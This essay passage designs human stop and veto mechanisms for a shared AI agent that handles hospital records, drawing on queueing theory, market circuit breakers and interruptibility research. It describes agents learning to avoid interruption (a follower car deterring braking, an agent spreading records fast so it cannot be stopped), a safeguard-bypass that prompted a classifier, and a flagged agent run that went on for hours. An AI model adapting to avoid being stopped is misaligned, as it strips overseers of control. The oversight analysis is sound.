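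A stop order can also halt more than intended. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July, after training a classifier to block a demonstrated method of bypassing the models' safeguards. The hospitals would face the same problem if their software could not separate the panel's records from the rest, because the panel would have to stop the whole pipeline to stop its own part.

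### Automatic stops

Stock markets avoid some of these difficulties by setting the rules for a stop in advance. In the United States, trading halts for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%, except near the end of the day. A fall of 20% closes the market until the next day. The 7% rule halted trading four times in March 2020, without anyone having to prove that prices were wrong or decide when to reopen.

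The hospitals could likewise halt the agent if it sent more than 50 files in an hour. That would catch a runaway agent but not a single harmful table. A 15-minute halt would be too short, because a principal who takes two hours on average to answer would need six hours for a 95% chance of responding before the agent restarted. Even after a longer halt, restarting on a timer is risky if nobody has found the fault.

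Traders may rush to sell as prices approach the threshold for a trading halt, a pattern economists call the magnet effect. An AI agent that learns from experience can also adapt its behavior to being stopped.

### Agents that learn from being stopped

In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong defined a safely interruptible agent as, roughly, one that learns the same behaviour whether or not people interrupt it during training. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) showed that several such agents can still go wrong when combined.

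In one example, one self-driving car follows another on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is too close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, which deters Adam from braking even though his brake still works.

Their definition for several agents requires that interruptions let the agents keep trying every action in every situation indefinitely, and that they not change what an agent learns from a given experience. Agents that observe one another's actions can meet both requirements with a suitable learning method, but those that see only their own actions can fail to meet them even in a very simple game.

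Suppose two agents score a point when they choose the same number, 0 or 1. The second currently prefers 1 and picks at random with probability *ε*. People interrupt it with probability *θ*, which forces it to choose 1. If the first agent chooses 0, its chance of a point is

(*ε*/2)(1 − *θ*).

With *ε* at 20%, this is 10% without interruptions and 5% if people interrupt half the time. The first agent observes only that 0 gives less reward, so it learns from interruptions to the other agent. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this problem disappears if every agent receives a signal whenever anyone is interrupted and ignores what happened in that step.

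The proof covers simple learners that keep a table of values, not neural networks, but it still suggests a risk for the hospitals if a developer trains later versions of their agent on its logs. If the panel rarely stops releases that many teams already use, the agent could learn to spread records quickly, much as Bob's car learned to stay close. Leaving stopped releases out of the training data would remove the penalty for being stopped, but it would also remove the evidence of what the panel objects to. If the panel stops releases only after seeing harm, the remaining data would also make the agent look safer than it is.

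### Who may stop it and who may restart it

Laws offer the principals little help with these decisions. Of 40 AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed, seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none fully specifies how to coordinate a stop or when operation may resume. Gardhouse and colleagues say that regulators lack suitable tools for intervening in agents' actions. The principals therefore need their own rules before a dispute arises.

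Stopping should require less evidence than restarting. If a faulty agent does 20 times as much harm per hour as a working one does good, pausing for an hour is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault exceeds one in 21. This is a reason to let any principal stop the agent on suspicion alone.

It is harder to decide who may lift the stop. If only the principal that ordered it can do so, one hospital can shut down everybody's research indefinitely. If the other three can lift it, they can override a veto. The principals can avoid both by separating the records from the agent:

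- Any principal can stop the use of its own records for as long as it likes.
- Any principal can pause the whole agent for a limited time, such as six hours, but cannot keep renewing the pause for the same reason.
- After the pause, the others can restart the agent without the objecting principal's records.

If the software cannot separate those records, the agent has to stay off, so the hospitals have a good reason to build the separation early.

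A stop order also has to work everywhere the agent runs. No principal controls the whole shared system, so a hospital that switches off its own copy may leave three others running. Blocking access to the records would stop all four copies from reading any more of them.

A sudden stop can do harm too. Perez notes that abruptly shutting down a chemical plant can cause the release that the operators want to prevent. If the hospitals' agent stops halfway through a reversal, it may close one researcher's account and leave five others open. A separate program should therefore keep the list of compensating steps and finish them while the agent is off.

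## How much speed a pipeline can keep

The four principals need a routine that lets most requests through quickly and still leaves each of them able to refuse. This routine affects both latency, which is how long one request waits, and throughput, which is how many requests finish in a day. A veto usually adds latency, but it doesn't have to reduce throughput.

### Why waiting need not slow the rest

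Little's law, a basic result about queues, connects the two:

*L* = *λW*,

where *λ* is the average number of requests that arrive per hour, *W* the average number of hours each one waits, and *L* the average number waiting at any moment. Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, gives a simple reason for it, which is that every item in a queue is also adding to its own waiting time. Suppose three requests wait two, four and six hours during an eight-hour day. That makes 12 hours of waiting. Divided by three requests, it gives an average wait of four hours. Divided by the eight hours of the day, it gives an average of 1.5 requests waiting, which is also 3/8 × 4. The order in which reviewers take the requests makes no difference to the law, and the requests don't have to arrive at a steady rate.

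If all 200 daily requests needed four signatures, 25 would arrive per working hour and each would wait 4.2 hours, so about 104 would be waiting at any moment. Once that backlog had built up, the pipeline would still finish 200 requests a day, as many as with no waiting, because waiting requests only take up space on a list.

Waiting requests slow other requests if they hold something the others need. Suppose the agent can keep only ten requests open at once (*L* = 10) and each stays open for an average of 4.2 hours (*W* = 4.2). The agent can then finish only 2.4 requests an hour, or 19 in an eight-hour day. Selective pausing avoids this limit if a paused request no longer counts as open.

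Reviewers' time is much scarcer than list space. Fully reviewing all 200 requests would take each reviewer 50 hours a day, so the actual wait would soon be far longer than 4.2 hours. A faster design has to reduce the reviewers' work.

### Three routes for 200 requests

An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues that systems which send every step for approval either become too slow to use or lead staff to bypass the controls. It recommends fast paths for routine, reversible work within already authorised limits, and rare slow paths for steps that are irreversible or cross a trust boundary. The article gives no measurements, but this division suits the hospital case and combines most of the mechanisms described so far.

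Suppose that no request on a given day matches a standing refusal. The software then sorts the 200 requests as follows:

| Route | Requests a day | Wait before work begins | Each reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing permission from all four principals | 170 | Seconds | None |
| Provisional start, with an 8.7-hour veto window | 24 | Seconds | 2 hours (5 minutes each) |
| Explicit consent from all four principals | 6 | 4.2 hours | 1.5 hours (15 minutes each) |
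| All requests | 200 | 7.5 minutes on average | 3.5 hours |

Little's law holds for each type of item separately, so the overall average wait is the average of the routes' waits, weighted by each route's share of requests. Only 3% of requests wait, for an average of 4.2 hours, so the average across all requests is about 7.5 minutes. If every principal had to approve every request, the average would be 4.2 hours even without a backlog.

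The provisional route saves time only if few of its releases go wrong. *Queue & AI* sets a similar condition for using AI in an overloaded office. Review time plus the expected time to repair missed errors must be less than the time people would need to do the work themselves. A five-minute check saves a reviewer ten minutes compared with a full review. If withdrawing a bad release takes her an hour, the provisional route saves time as long as she has to withdraw fewer than one in six releases.

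The reviewers also need slack. *SARC* uses a standard queueing formula to show how waits grow as reviewers approach their capacity. For a single reviewer who needs *s* minutes per request on average and is busy for a share *ρ* of her day, the average wait in the queue is

*sρ*/(1 − *ρ*).

In this design, *s* is seven minutes. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and that review times vary widely. The waits below are in addition to the two hours a principal takes on average to answer.

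| Requests sent to reviewers each day | Share of an eight-hour day | Average extra wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 44% | 5 minutes |
| 60 | 88% | 49 minutes |
| 66 | 96% | 3 hours |
| 69 | Over 100% | Grows without limit |

The principals therefore need to consider how many reviewers they have when they write their sorting rules. *SARC* suggests telling the agent the rules in advance so that it attempts fewer actions that need a person's decision. For example, the agent could merge small cells in a table before it proposes the release. If this cut the reviewers' load from 60 requests to 30, the extra wait would fall from 49 minutes to five. The software would still check every release.

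Each reviewer can use only part of her remaining four and a half hours for more reviews. Mitchell and colleagues point out that routine decisions encourage quick, automatic judgement, and that people don't easily switch to slow analysis in the middle of a task. A reviewer who has just glanced at 24 provisional releases is poorly prepared for a full review. She would do better to handle the six consent requests first, in a separate block of time.

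### What slips through

The design is fast because 170 of the 200 requests each day go ahead without anyone looking at them first. If 1% of those 170 deserved a refusal, 1.7 a day would go ahead anyway, or about 425 in a year of 250 working days. Adding signatures to the other routes would not catch any of them.

The harm from a mistake depends on what the fast route can do. If the route can open accounts in the secure environment but cannot send files, the principals can still close an account when they discover a mistake.

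To discover mistakes, each reviewer could fully check eight randomly chosen fast-route requests a day. This would take two hours and bring her daily working time to 5.5 hours. At a 1% error rate, she would find a bad release about once every 12 or 13 working days. If she checked 300 requests over nearly eight weeks and found no bad releases, she could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%. The sample would catch only about 5% of bad releases, so principals would mainly use it to decide when to withdraw a standing permission.

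If a slow panel takes 24 hours on average to answer, requests that need explicit consent wait about that long, and the average wait over all 200 requests rises from 7.5 to about 44 minutes. Researchers might accept that, but the panel would lose most of its control over the provisional route, because the 8.7-hour window would close before the panel could object to 17 of the 24 releases.

Lengthening the window to 72 working hours would restore a 95% chance without delaying the start of any work. But with three provisional releases starting per working hour, Little's law gives an average of 216 open at once, compared with 26 under the shorter window. Somebody may have to throw away the work in any of those 216, and the researchers would wait nine working days for their files.

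### Who controls the sorting

Whoever decides which route a request takes also decides whether a principal has a chance to refuse it. The sorting rules therefore need the same protection as the review triggers:

- Each principal assigns every type of request to a route, and the software uses the strictest of the four choices.
- A request that no rule covers goes to explicit consent.
- Any principal can move a type of request to a stricter route on its own. Moving it to a looser one takes all four.
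- The agent can suggest a stricter route for a request but never a looser one.

A principal can also move a single request to a stricter route before its commit point. This right is of little use on the fast route, where a request finishes in seconds, so a principal has to change the rule for that route before the next request arrives.

One principal's caution can overload the others. If the panel moved 30 requests a day from the fast route to explicit consent, and all four principals had to review them, every reviewer would have 11 hours of work a day. These requests should need only the panel's consent, because the hospitals' standing permissions still cover them. Only the panel would then have the extra seven and a half hours of work. Its backlog would still delay the hospitals' research, but a principal with a veto can always cause that kind of delay.

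Reid and colleagues suggest letting software handle low-risk, reversible actions and having people review any that are irreversible, external, novel or uncertain. This is a sensible starting point for four principals who have not yet written their rules. If they disagree about what counts as low risk, they can use the strictest choice without having to reach agreement.

### When rivals do not wait

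A rival pipeline without vetoes would answer every request in seconds, and customers might prefer it. The pressure to drop the veto also increases as AI gets faster. Suppose a job takes ten hours, eight for computing and two waiting for the principals to answer. Removing the wait makes the job 1.25 times as fast. If the computing becomes a hundred times faster, it takes about five minutes, and removing the wait makes the job 26 times as fast.

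In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) describe this pressure among companies that use AI agents to develop AI. They argue from Amdahl's law that the part of a process nobody speeds up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. They add that companies have the most to lose by waiting when they believe an early lead could become permanent, as several of these companies do. Human review at such companies is already very selective. Anthropic reports that its automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week and that people review about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues present the trend as a danger that governments should monitor, but it is also evidence that competing companies may drop a slow human step.

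Because only a small share of requests must wait, a rival would beat the combined design by just 7.5 minutes on an average request, which few researchers would notice. But the delays add up when each step depends on the one before. A project that needs ten requests in sequence has a 26% chance of at least one wait for consent, and a project that needs a hundred requests waits a total of 12.5 hours on average. The agent can shorten this by asking early. If three of the hundred requests need consent and it submits all three at the start, the last answer arrives after about 6.2 hours on average.

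Waiting for human input delays each task but need not reduce a pipeline's throughput. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. An operator that kept five such sessions open for each one it can run at a time would still use all its computing capacity, as long as people could answer the extra questions.

Another answer is a minimum delay that applies to every competitor. The US stock exchange IEX slows all incoming orders by 350 microseconds with a 38-mile coil of fibre-optic cable. According to *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Rosenbaum, 2026), the delay counters traders who see a price change on one exchange and race to buy at the old price on another. While their orders pass through the coil, IEX's software can update or cancel the old price. Citadel Securities, a large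 high-frequency trading firm, went to court to stop IEX from using the same method for options, arguing among other things that it would place an undue burden on competition. The court rejected the challenge in May 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Securities Loses Court Fight Over New IEX Options Venue* (2026) reported that the ruling cleared IEX's new options exchange to open later in the year.

The case shows that a regulator can approve a deliberate delay without unlawfully restricting competition, and that a delay that applies to everyone can remove the reward for being fastest. IEX delays only the orders, not the software's protective response. The hospitals should likewise delay releases but never refusals. But an 8.7-hour window is about 90 million times as long as IEX's delay. IEX also chose its delay, and stock traders can use other exchanges. For markets in which many companies' agents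 trade, Reid and colleagues propose mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction, mainly to prevent runaway feedback. They also suggest clearance periods, in which a principal can stop a deal before it becomes final.

Legal duties could bind competitors in the same way, but European law does not yet help much. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reported in April 2026 that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, and that the technical standard on human oversight was still a working draft. Even the finished rules will require human oversight, which is different from giving each of several principals a veto.

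The four principals are in a better position than most because they hold records that a rival cannot get without them. A researcher who wants those records has to accept the wait. The replies are weakest for companies that are racing to build the same product, have nothing scarce to withhold, and follow no common rule. If only one of them keeps its vetoes, it may well fall behind.

### Urgent, irreversible and disputed

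For some actions, no design works. Suppose doctors abroad find that a batch of a drug was contaminated and ask to download the records of everyone who received it. They need the records within 30 minutes, nobody could take them back once downloaded, and the panel objects because the records also list the patients' other diagnoses.

If any one of these three conditions were missing, the principals would have a solution. They could discuss a request that was not urgent, or start a reversible one provisionally. If nobody objected in principle, they could release the file at once under a standing permission. When all three conditions hold, waiting has the same effect as refusing, and sending the file overrides the veto.

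Until the panel answers, the agent can't tell whether the request is disputed. With the usual average response time of two hours, each principal has a 22% chance of answering within 30 minutes. Reviewers on call would answer faster, but they might still refuse. Treating silence as refusal protects the veto, but the doctors then don't get the file.

The principals can make such cases rarer. The panel could agree in advance that, in an emergency, treating doctors will receive names and drug batches but not the other diagnoses. The charter has to state whether the veto holds in the cases that remain. An emergency exception that lets the hospitals override the panel may be reasonable, but the panel then has no veto in those cases.

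### What an operator could publish

Outsiders can't tell from a charter whether the vetoes in it work. An operator could publish three kinds of figures that would help.

The first is the share of actions that each principal could have refused in time. The figures below assume the 8.7-hour window, hospitals that answer after two hours on average, and a panel that takes 24 hours.

| Route | Each hospital could have refused in time | The panel could have refused in time |
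|---|---|---|
| Standing permission (170) | Only by changing its rule beforehand | Only by changing its rule beforehand |
| Provisional start (24) | 23.7 | 7.3 |
| Explicit consent (6) | 6 | 6 |

The operator should keep the routes separate. Counting all 170 standing permissions as chances to refuse would give the panel a total of 92%, which looks healthy even though the panel misses most of the provisional releases. The operator should also report each principal separately and highlight the weakest. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a way to describe what a company's AI agents may do and how well the company controls them. It similarly rates the evidence on four aspects of an agent and uses the lowest rating as the headline.

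Operators should measure response time until the action has stopped. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. An operator that published only the time until human review began would have reported 18 minutes.

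The second figure is the number of refusals by each principal, along with how long its reviewers take and how often they ask for changes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* treats such records as evidence of whether human approval is real, because an agent whose reviewer approves everything by reflex is in practice more autonomous than its documents state. A low number of refusals may mean that the panel is content or that its reviewer has stopped reading.

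Planted test cases, the third measure, help distinguish the two. Pistillo and colleagues note that US airport screeners already see fictitious weapons on their X-ray screens, and that clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results only the examiners know. Each principal should write its own test cases, since only the panel knows what it would refuse. Some cases should test whether the sorting sends a harmful request that looks routine to a reviewer. The operator could also report every real request that went out by a looser route than the rules required.

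People behave differently when they suspect a test, so reviewers will probably do better in the test than in their normal work. It would also be useful, as Reid and colleagues suggest, to have people judge past requests with ample time and compare their judgements with what reviewers decided under their normal load.

It also matters who produces the figures. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* distinguishes claims a company compiles from its own documents, tests it runs itself, and tests a qualified outsider runs. The hospitals' operator has an interest in good results, so the panel should be able to choose the outsider, or at least refuse one.
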